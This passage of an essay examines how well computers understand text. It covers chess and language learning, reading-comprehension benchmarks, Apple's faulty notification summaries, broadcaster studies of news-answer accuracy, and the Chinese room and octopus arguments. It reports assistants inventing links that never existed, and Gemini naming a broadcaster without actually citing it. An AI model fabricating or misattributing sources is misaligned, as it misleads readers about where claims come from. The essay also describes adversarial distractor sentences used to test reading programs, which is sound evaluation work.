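| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits each | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words at 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words at 300 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 words at 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Structures of 111 textbook sentences | 697 |
| Total | | About 12.5 million |

The figure for grammar is surprisingly small. A three-word sentence can be grouped in two ways, as in "Bill (met John)" and "(Jill's sister) cried", so knowing the right grouping takes one bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, which takes about 14 bits. The researchers added up the bits for 111 sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the main constructions of English. Doubling the number of constructions brings the total to only 1,394 bits.

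Meaning accounts for nearly all of the total, and it is also the least certain estimate. The researchers treated a word's meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and assumed that learning the word supplies one bit for each dimension. Under other plausible assumptions, the total could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

The central estimate is only a third larger than the main memory of FRUMP's computer. But it covers knowledge of the language and leaves out most of what a reader knows about the world. It includes the meaning of "girdle", for instance, but not what happened to the market for girdles.

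In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the total amount a person remembers. For one of his methods, he used experiments that tested people's memory of text and pictures, and calculated that they retained roughly two bits a second. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 3 billion bits, before allowing for gradual forgetting.

Landauer also estimated memory from how well people recognize pictures they have seen before. Suppose the brain stores each picture as a random code of 13 bits. There are 8,192 such codes, so after a person has seen 1,000 pictures, a new one will match a stored code by chance about 11 percent of the time. Longer codes make these false matches rarer, so Landauer could work out the code length from how often people mistook new pictures for old ones. He arrived at 10 to 14 bits per picture. Mollica and Piantadosi report that all his methods gave a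 total of around a billion bits, which is also what Turing allowed for the imitation game. In reply to a critic, Landauer stressed that he had estimated how much people remember, and that the brain might use far more capacity to do it.

### What a chess master knows

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost this advantage. Evidently his memory was ordinary, but he recognized familiar groups of pieces and could remember each group as one item.

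Simon and Kevin Gilmartin then wrote a program that recalled positions using a store of several hundred such patterns. They extrapolated from its performance to estimate that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and 50,000 became the usual figure. Dennis Holding objected that about 2,500 would be enough if players treated a pattern as the same wherever it appeared on the board. Simon and Fernand Gobet responded by testing players on mirror images of ordinary positions. The players remembered the mirror images less well, as expected if patterns are tied to particular squares. Simon and Gobet's later simulations of the best players used up to 300,000 patterns.

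Simon and Chase guessed that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. In a 2007 survey by Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet, players needed 11,000 hours of practice on average to reach master level, though one needed only about 3,000. Counts of the games masters study are harder to find, but a player who spent ten minutes on each game could study 60,000 games, or about 5 million positions, in 10,000 hours. AlphaZero played more than 700 times as many games in training.

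The difference between chess and language is much smaller for people than for machines. Hearing 100 million words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute takes about 11,000 hours.

| | Language | Chess | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examples for a machine | 15 trillion tokens | 530 million positions | 28,000 |
| Examples for a person | 130 million tokens | 5 million positions | 26 |
| Hours for a person | 11,000 | 10,000 | About 1 |
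| Items a person stores | 40,000 words | 50,000 patterns | About 1 |

The first ratio falls to 1,000 if we count move values instead of positions. The second might be lower too, because players also imagine positions that never reach the board. A player who imagined one position per second would imagine 36 million in 10,000 hours.

These comparisons are between exceptional skill at chess and ordinary skill with language. Nearly every child learns to talk, but most people who practise chess for years never become masters. By that measure, chess is harder for people than language, as Kasparov assumed in 1989.

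A chess student can learn the rules from a few pages, but also starts with a lot of other knowledge, including the language the pages are written in. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) gave ten general language models 1,000 positions in chess notation, and all ten scored 0 percent for legal moves, perhaps partly because the format was unusual. He then trained two small models on between 1,000 and a million examples of masters' moves, and they learned to propose legal ones.

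### Why people need fewer words

Many linguists have argued that children must be born with some knowledge of how languages work, because the sentences a child hears fit many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. The BabyLM results weaken this argument. Wilcox and colleagues looked at the constructions most discussed in the debate, such as turning "He is here" into "Is he here?", and found that the 2023 models did about as well on them as on the other constructions tested. Networks with no grammar built in can therefore learn much of this grammar from 100 million words, though children may learn it in another way.

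Inborn grammar would also do little to reduce the data people need if there are only about 700 bits of grammar to learn. The human genome holds roughly 6 billion bits, most of which have nothing to do with the brain, and it could not contain facts such as Queens and Brooklyn being different parts of the city. Evolution may instead have produced a better method of learning, which would reduce the data needed for every subject. This explanation seems more promising to me than inborn grammar, but nobody knows what the method is.

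Children also see and handle the things that people talk about. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that this gives them more data than any language model gets. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte a second, a child receives about 115 terabytes in the 16,000 waking hours of its first four years. Kimi K2 was trained on roughly 70 terabytes of text. Much of this visual data is repetitive, but it would teach a child where the piano is when Ali turns.

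Other evidence suggests that sight matters less than this. Children born blind learn to talk well, though they still have touch, hearing and movement. BabyLM entrants could also train models on captioned pictures, but no model trained that way beat the organizers' own. This is weak evidence about what children gain from moving around a room, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for that experience.

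Children get answers and corrections from conversation. In 2025, BabyLM tested whether similar feedback helps language models, with a track in which a larger model could respond to the one in training. In the winning entry, described in *Once Upon a Time* (2025), the larger model scored the smaller one's stories. Charpentier and colleagues report that less than a million words of this practice improved the storytelling about as much as far more ordinary text would have. But no model in the track did better overall than the best ones trained on text alone. Models trained mainly on dialogue did even worse. Those in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) got at most 56 percent of the sentence pairs right, compared with 72 percent for the standard model.

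Children also choose what to attend to, and a similar idea has helped models a little. Several 2025 entrants selected training examples based on the model's uncertainty or on each example's effect on its predictions, and this worked better than an order chosen by people. The gains were far too small to explain a factor of 100,000.

One could argue that the comparison is unfair because a language model stores far more knowledge than any one reader. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 could hold about 2 trillion bits, some 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person. It trained on about 120,000 times as many tokens as a child meets, or about 60 times as many per bit of storage. On these very rough figures, wider knowledge would account for about three of the five orders of magnitude in the gap.

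But the BabyLM models get no more words than a child and still know less about everyday life, so wider knowledge can't be the whole explanation. If models could learn from as few words as a child does, the limited supply of text would also matter much less, since 300 trillion tokens are enough for more than two million childhoods.

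## How well computers now understand news articles

In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher than people on a reading test called SQuAD, and several news outlets reported that computers could now read better than humans. But the programs could only copy a string of words from a passage, so they couldn't have answered yes or no to McCarthy's question about whether Mr. Hug wanted to be crushed. A program could do well on most reading tests of the time with very little understanding.

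### Filling in the names

CNN and the Daily Mail used to publish a few summary points with each article on their websites. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kocisky and colleagues (2015) turned these points into questions by blanking out a name for the program to fill in. For the report about Mr. Hug, a question might have been "Two robbers pushed ___ down an elevator shaft." Nobody had to write the questions by hand, so the researchers could make more than a million, enough to train a neural network.

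They also replaced the names in each article with arbitrary markers, because a program could otherwise have filled some blanks without reading the article. For example, a reader familiar with the Daily Mail could guess that the missing word in "Could Saccharin help beat ___?" is "cancer".

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) went through 100 of the CNN questions by hand to see what each required. They also trained a neural network on the task.

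| What the question required | Questions | Network's correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching the words next to the blank | 13 | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Following a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because of errors in replacing names | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

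Only two questions clearly required more than one sentence of the article to answer. People could not reliably answer a quarter of the questions, so the network's 74 correct answers were close to the most anyone could expect. A simpler program got 66 right using clues such as how often a name appeared in the article and whether the words around it matched those around the blank. *NewsQA* (2016) introduced a harder test on news stories and notes that the best programs nearly matched people on the CNN and Daily Mail questions.

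A million examples had taught these programs to find the right sentence, but a million more of the same kind would have done little to teach them to combine sentences, because so few of the questions required it.

### A sentence about Jeff Dean

SQuAD has 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a string of words in the paragraph. Its F1 score gives credit for partly correct answers. If the right answer is "John Elway" and a program answers "Elway", its answer has no wrong words but only half of the right ones, so its F1 score is 67 percent.

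In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether programs could ignore an irrelevant sentence added to the end of a paragraph. They made the sentence from the question the program had to answer.

1. A program changes important words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
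2. It picks a false answer of roughly the right type, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. People correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

One paragraph described how John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and a program correctly named him when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the paragraph, the program answered Jeff Dean instead.

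The average F1 score of 16 programs fell from 75 to 36 percent when the test used the most confusing of up to five such sentences. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but choosing the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score. With one added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the programs about 29. Microsoft and Alibaba got their results six months later on the ordinary version of the test, where programs could usually find the answer by looking for a sentence that resembled the question.

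### The lost wallet and the singer

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that no machine could reliably understand even a simple story. Their argument appears in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*.

One of Marcus and Davis's examples was Google's Talk to Books, which Kurzweil had presented the year before. It compared a question with the sentences in 100,000 books and returned the 20 most similar. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the 20 results correctly named Judas, but none did when they asked who "sold out" his teacher for 30 coins.

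Marcus and Davis also used a passage from a children's book in which a boy asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a wallet. Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has. A reader knows why he slapped his pocket, and that he hadn't missed the wallet until the boy spoke. In November 2018 they put four easier questions about the story to one of the best programs then available. It got two right, answered one incoherently, and wrongly named Thompson as the person who had found the wallet.

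Marcus and Davis's newspaper example was a New York Times report from 25 April 2017, which began with the fact that Ella Fitzgerald would have turned 100 that day. In it, a saxophonist who had played with her in 1990 compared her to a vintage bottle of wine. They asked whether she was alive in 1860, which a reader can work out by subtracting 100 from 2017 and knowing that nobody is alive before being born. They also asked whether the saxophonist thought Fitzgerald was an alcoholic drink.

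Marcus and Davis thought machine reading was possible but still fairly distant. That was a reasonable judgement of the programs they had tried, but it was out of date within about a year. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they tested it and published many of its mistakes. However, they had chosen problems they expected to be difficult and dropped those that a game built on a version of GPT-3 handled well, so their list can't be used to estimate how often the model goes wrong.

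### With the article in front of the model

GPT-3 answered 21 of McCarthy's questions correctly in 2021, but that count is generous because Summers-Stay and colleagues considered about five of its answers arguable. They also gave the questions to smaller versions of the model. The sizes given for those versions are estimates because OpenAI hadn't published them.

| Version of GPT-3 | Parameters | Correct out of 25 |
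|---|---:|---:|
| Ada | 350 million | 12 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 15 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 17 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 15 |
| Curie, with extra training | 6.7 billion | 18 |
| Davinci, with extra training | 175 billion | 21 |

Davinci had about 500 times as many parameters as Ada and got three more answers right. Extra training, which included examples of question-answering, raised Davinci's score by another six. Telling the original Davinci to read the passage and answer from it raised its score by three. So the network already contained some of the necessary information, but its answers didn't always reflect it, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested about RoBERTa. With only 25 questions, differences of one or two mean little.

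The best version could name attempted murder as one of the crimes, although the reporter doesn't use the term. It could also explain why a boy in another story calls his friend's huge dog an elephant. It did worse on questions that took several steps to work out. Asked how old Mr. Hug would be in 2020 if the robbery had happened in 1975, it answered 91 instead of 106. It also wrongly answered that the elevator car had reached the springs before Mr. Hug finished falling.

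The model may have seen McCarthy's memorandum during training, though the researchers thought this unlikely because the model did about as well on their new questions. A stricter check is to use stories that aren't public. Speech therapists use one such collection, the Discourse Comprehension Test, to assess people with brain damage. Its questions cover main ideas and details, both stated and implied. In March 2024 researchers gave GPT-4 eleven of the stories, with eight yes-or-no questions about each. It scored slightly higher than a group of 40 people without brain damage, but the difference could easily have been chance, since both did very well.

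Computers have also become much better at doing arithmetic with what they read. In 2019 Dheeru Dua and colleagues published DROP, a test in which a program must count, compare or subtract things mentioned in a passage. Many of the passages are reports of American football games, and a question might ask how much longer one touchdown pass was than another. People scored about 96 percent F1, while the best existing program scored 33. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported 92 percent for its reasoning model, R1.

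The models of 2026 are stronger still, and can probably answer nearly everything McCarthy asked about an ordinary news story, and most of what a competent reader could. Results for summaries are more mixed. In 2023 Tianyi Zhang and colleagues at Stanford hired freelance writers to summarize news articles, and found that people judged the best language model's summaries about as good as the writers'. They also found that the original CNN and Daily Mail summary points, which researchers had long treated as the correct answers, were worse than the best model's summaries.

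Models do less well when a summary has to preserve the limits of a claim. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of scientific papers with summaries by experts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to generalize too broadly, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made this worse.

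Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, measures how often models add claims that are not in the text they summarize. In November 2025 it introduced a harder test with longer documents. The best-scoring models added something unsupported in roughly 3 percent of summaries, but several of the most capable reasoning models, including GPT-5, did so in more than 10 percent. Another program marks the summaries, and there is no comparable figure for people, who also add things when they summarize.

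### Apple's notifications

In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that combined several iPhone notifications into one summary. In November it summarized a New York Times alert as "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Israel's prime minister, but nobody had arrested him.

To avoid this mistake, a reader has to know that a warrant permits an arrest but doesn't guarantee one. This court has no police and depends on governments to carry out its warrants. A reader would also expect the arrest of a prime minister to be a much bigger story than the warrant. FRUMP made a similar mistake when it reported that Arab states had given Idi Amin money they had only promised.

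In December 2024, the feature showed users of the BBC's app a summary saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. He was alive in custody, charged with killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson. In January, a summary said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship when he had only reached the final, which he won a few hours later. The BBC had complained in December, and Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025.

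The argument from growing capacity explains these mistakes fairly well. Apple wanted the feature to run on the phone, so it used a model with only about 3 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably have made fewer mistakes. But the model also had only a headline or a sentence from each notification to read, without the rest of the article, which could have contradicted a wrong guess about who shot whom.

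### Asking about current news

People often ask an assistant such as ChatGPT about the news without giving it an article. The assistant then has to find reports, decide which are current, read them and cite its sources. According to a Reuters Institute survey that Advanced Television cites in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10 percent of respondents now use chatbots for news.

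The BBC published the first large test in February 2025. Its journalists rated 362 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 51 percent of them. For instance, Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, but the service recommends vaping as one way to quit.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In EBU/BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), each broadcaster asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and told them to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, collected in late May and early June 2025, and found a significant problem in 45 percent and at least a minor one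 in 81 percent.

| Significant problem | BBC, December 2024 | BBC, May–June 2025 | All 22 broadcasters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | 6% |

Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of all answers. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind would have been about 34 percent instead of 45. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant problems in 18 to 22 percent of their answers.

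The BBC's own figures improved over six months. The fall from 51 to 37 percent is too large to be chance, but the fall in accuracy problems from 31 to 25 percent could be, because the second sample had only 237 answers. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison isn't exact.

None of the broadcasters had journalists write answers to the same questions for others to rate, so there is no human baseline. The raters also worked for organizations with an interest in the outcome, some of which are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their articles. Whether an answer names the right pope is a matter of fact, but the raters' interest could affect how severely they judge missing context or a link to Wikipedia.

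*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish repetition of the study, presented in January, with results close to those from other countries. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, began a regular test with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. From mid-July 2026, it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, or about 7,700 answers in total if none are missing.

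TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes an accuracy test of five chatbots. Their answers were usually right, and they resisted well-established false claims, but they sometimes answered the same question differently on different days. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

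### Finding, dating, sourcing and reading

These studies count an answer as flawed whether the assistant misread an article or never found it. Readers can use the examples in the EBU/BBC report to tell the two causes apart, though the report doesn't count them separately.

The assistants sometimes failed to find the right article. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 elections instead of those held a month before the question. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no information about why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject.

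In other cases the assistant found a report but did not account for its age. Copilot stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The article may well have been correct when the BBC published it nearly 20 years earlier, and Copilot may have otherwise understood it.

An assistant can answer correctly and still get its sources wrong. Gemini answered a question about the Los Angeles fires by repeatedly citing CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led there. The test asked for a particular broadcaster's reporting, and the EBU/BBC researchers suggest that Gemini responded to this request by mentioning the broadcaster's name. Several assistants also produced links to pages that had never existed.

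In other cases, the assistants misread their sources. Gemini claimed that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Gemini had found a current and relevant source but misunderstood how tariffs and fentanyl were related, much as FRUMP did with "killed" and the girdle designer. ChatGPT reported that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, although its BBC source made clear that the new investigation had begun during his appeal. To answer McCarthy's question about which of Mr. Hug's arms was injured first, a computer must also put events in order.

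Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and mistakenly concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. Readers can assume that nobody else was in the furniture store with Mr. Hug and the robbers, because the reporter would probably have mentioned it, but they can't make a similar assumption when a website hasn't covered an event at all.

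Some answers are hard to attribute to a single cause. A Copilot answer from May 2025 identified Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death, 21 April. The first statement was out of date, but a competent reader would have noticed that the second contradicted it.

Even without counting sourcing problems, questions about fast-moving or disputed events caused the most trouble. Nearly half the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did nearly half of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Only 9 percent of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup did. Assistants can also mislead people while getting the facts right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots gave correct facts but failed on context and judgement,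 and subtly made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

### What more data would fix

In the EBU study, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem, and 20 percent had a significant problem with accuracy. Fewer than half of the flawed answers were therefore significantly inaccurate. The rest had poor sourcing, missing context or some other fault. Developers can build an assistant to check that its links work and match its claims without training it on more text.

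Many of the accuracy problems were out-of-date facts, which more old text would not correct. An assistant needed one recent article to name the new pope in May 2025, and a basis for relying on that article over what it had already learned.

If half of the accuracy problems were misreadings, which is only a guess, misreadings affected about 10 percent of all answers, or 22 percent of the flawed ones. More training text and larger models would probably remove some of these, and might also improve the assistants' judgement about context. I estimate that more data alone would fix between a tenth and a quarter of the flawed answers. The share would probably be higher for Apple's summaries, if the phone had room for a larger model.

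The BBC's two rounds loosely fit this estimate. ChatGPT used the same model, GPT-4o, both times, and its accuracy did not improve. Gemini improved the most, with significant accuracy problems falling from 46 to 25 percent of its answers. Google may have changed both the model and how it searched, so the improvement can't be credited to training alone.

Full Fact's test provides clearer examples of mistakes that more text wouldn't fix. On 4 August, Gemini calculated how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August, which gives 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini had the figures it needed but didn't account for the mismatch in dates.

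Assistants also rarely decline to answer, and did so for only 17 of 3,113 questions in the EBU study. Researchers at OpenAI have argued that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.6 points on average, so declining is better. Developers can penalize wrong answers without collecting more text, though a model may then become too cautious, as GPT-3 did with some questions about Mr. Hug.

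## Whether learning from text can amount to understanding

A computer that could answer every question about Mr. Hug as well as a competent reader would pass the working test of understanding. Some philosophers and linguists think it still might not understand a word of the report, however much text it had learned from. If they are right, more storage and computation can improve a computer's answers but cannot make it understand.

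### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind began as a criticism of the Yale programs that used scripts. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, told a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers know he didn't eat it without being told. A program with a script for restaurants could give the same answer, and Schank's group claimed that such a program understood the story. Searle disagreed, and thought his objection applied to any computer program.

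Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands back other Chinese symbols. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing more than he has, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

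The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to three steps:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, anything that runs it will understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program isn't enough.

Many critics accept that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

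The philosopher David Cole replied that this makes no difference. If the people outside asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers would express the memories and opinions of somebody else, whom the program had in effect created. Cole's reply doesn't prove that such a person exists, but it shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that nobody in the room understands it.

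Other critics agree that the program in the room understands nothing, but think that a computer with cameras and arms could learn what a hamburger is. Searle objected that a camera would only send the man more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this objection might show that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, but not that every kind of link would fail.

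Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he wrote that a computer's understanding "is zero". On this view, progress from FRUMP to the models of 2026 has brought computers no closer to understanding the news.

### Searle's review of Kurzweil

In April 1999 Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. He accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power for the sake of argument, then asked why more computing power should produce more intelligence.

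Searle's main example was Deep Blue. He argued that a man who had never heard of chess could look up meaningless symbols in a rule book and hand back others that won games, without understanding chess. The computer's symbols could just as well stand for baseball plays or dance steps. Searle thought Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers. He also compared simulating a brain with simulating a stomach, and pointed out that even a perfect simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza. Neural networks didn't change his mind, because an ordinary computer can carry out any calculation that a neural network can.

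Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books in May that he had called adequate computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human intelligence. He expected the rest to come from studying the brain and copying how it works, so he did not fully accept the argument from growing computing capacity himself. On the Chinese room, he wrote that he understands English although none of his neurons do. He added that a program able to give convincing answers would fill billions of pages, and the man in the room would need millions of years to follow it.

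Modern language models allow a rough check of that figure. A model the size of Kimi K2 performs about 64 billion operations for each token. A man doing one operation a second without rest would need about 2,000 years per token, or a million years for an answer of 500 tokens. Kurzweil's guess was reasonable. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such a process would understand.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had made a similar point in 1990 with an example from physics. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves too. But someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees nothing, because the waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible, and might wrongly conclude that light doesn't consist of electromagnetic waves. If the magnet moved fast enough, it would produce visible light. The example shows that a slow version of a process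 may be misleading, but it doesn't show that faster computation turns symbols into understanding.

Searle replied to Kurzweil in the same issue that he had never supposed a man could carry out the program, and that even billions of steps would only rearrange symbols. The man cannot get from the symbols to what they mean, and Searle thought the whole computer could not either. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, blamed the dispute on a conflict between the intuitions of traditional philosophers and the findings of newer sciences of the mind.

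### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) make a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is extremely good at finding patterns taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, but it has never seen the islands or anything the two people write about.

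The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk easily. When the other islander says she has made a coconut catapult, it can get away with praising the idea. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

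1. The meaning of a sentence connects its words to something outside language, such as an object or what the speaker wants to convey.
2. Text contains only the words.
3. Nobody can learn a connection from material that contains only one end of it.

If these premises are true, the amount of text doesn't matter. Bender and Koller let the octopus listen for as long as it liked. They compared it to a model that has read any number of programs in Java, a programming language, but has never seen what any of them does. It would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, because its training data didn't include what running a program means. They admitted that real collections of Java code often include tests, which state the correct output for a given input. A model that could recognize and interpret these tests might learn some of what the programs mean.

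The story about the bear is less convincing now. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered the islander's plea with "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model would give sensible advice, because people have written a great deal about bears. Models now also answer many questions that nobody has asked before, so they must be doing something more efficient than memorizing replies. This counts against Bender and Koller's argument that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies because people always find new things to talk about.

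This failure doesn't refute the general argument, because giving good advice about bears doesn't prove that a model connects the word to the animals. Bender and Koller had already considered a similar case, in which programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They suggested that if these programs became as accurate as other translation programs, we might have to conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But if even perfect translation wouldn't count as understanding, then perfect answers about a newspaper article wouldn't either.

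They also limited their claim to systems trained on text alone. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from pictures, from contact with people, or from reading tests with the correct answers marked. Developers now train most leading assistants partly on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers, so the argument no longer strictly applies to them.

Bender and Koller also cited evidence that Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and that toddlers learn names for things best when an adult is focused on the same object. This is good evidence about how children learn language, but much weaker evidence about what a machine could learn from 100,000 times as many words.

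### Meaning without objects, and words with a history

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rejected the premise that meaning depends on a connection to objects. Their main example was the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, exist only as a barcode, or be larger than a house, though people usually picture a small piece of paper. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so the objects can't fix the meaning. The meaning depends instead on what a stamp is for. People pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery.

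Text contains a lot of information about these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compared inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They didn't claim that language models have complete human concepts, and they agreed that the octopus would be missing things such as what a coconut looks like. But a person can know what "water" means without knowing that it is H₂O.

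This also suggests an answer to Searle's remark about baseball. A few symbols with a few rules could stand for almost anything. But if a model has learned how pantyhose relates to legs, shops, fashion and the ruin of girdle makers, it would be very hard to interpret all those relations as being about baseball. Researchers have matched words between two languages using only the relations among words within each language.

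Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defended language models in nearly the opposite way. They accepted that meaning requires words to refer to things, but argued that this is surprisingly easy. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern isn't about anyone. Now suppose a student named Luke reads the same sentence in a short article, knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and sends it in a text message. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it can be false about Peano only if Luke's word "Peano" refers to him.

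Luke's beliefs can't explain this, since the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the explanation is that Luke got the name from other people, whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use both words, because other speakers know the difference. A language model also gets its words from people, so its training text is more than a collection of shapes. When it answers a question about "Mr. Hug", the name may refer to a salesman in Brooklyn even though the model, like most readers, has never met him.

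Mandelkern and Linzen called this argument incomplete. It works only if a language model belongs to the community whose words it uses, or is suitably connected to that community. A speaker may also need to intend to use words as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether a model can have such an intention.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a language model understands the things its words refer to. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him, and a language model could likewise use "hamburger" to refer to hamburgers without knowing that people don't usually eat burned ones.

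### Reading a chess position from inside a model

Piantadosi and Hill thought that finding out which concepts a model has requires examining how its internal states relate to each other. Chess is a convenient place to start because researchers know exactly what a model ought to represent. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter language model on 16 million Lichess games. The model learned to predict the next character from the written moves alone, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules or any indication that there was a board.

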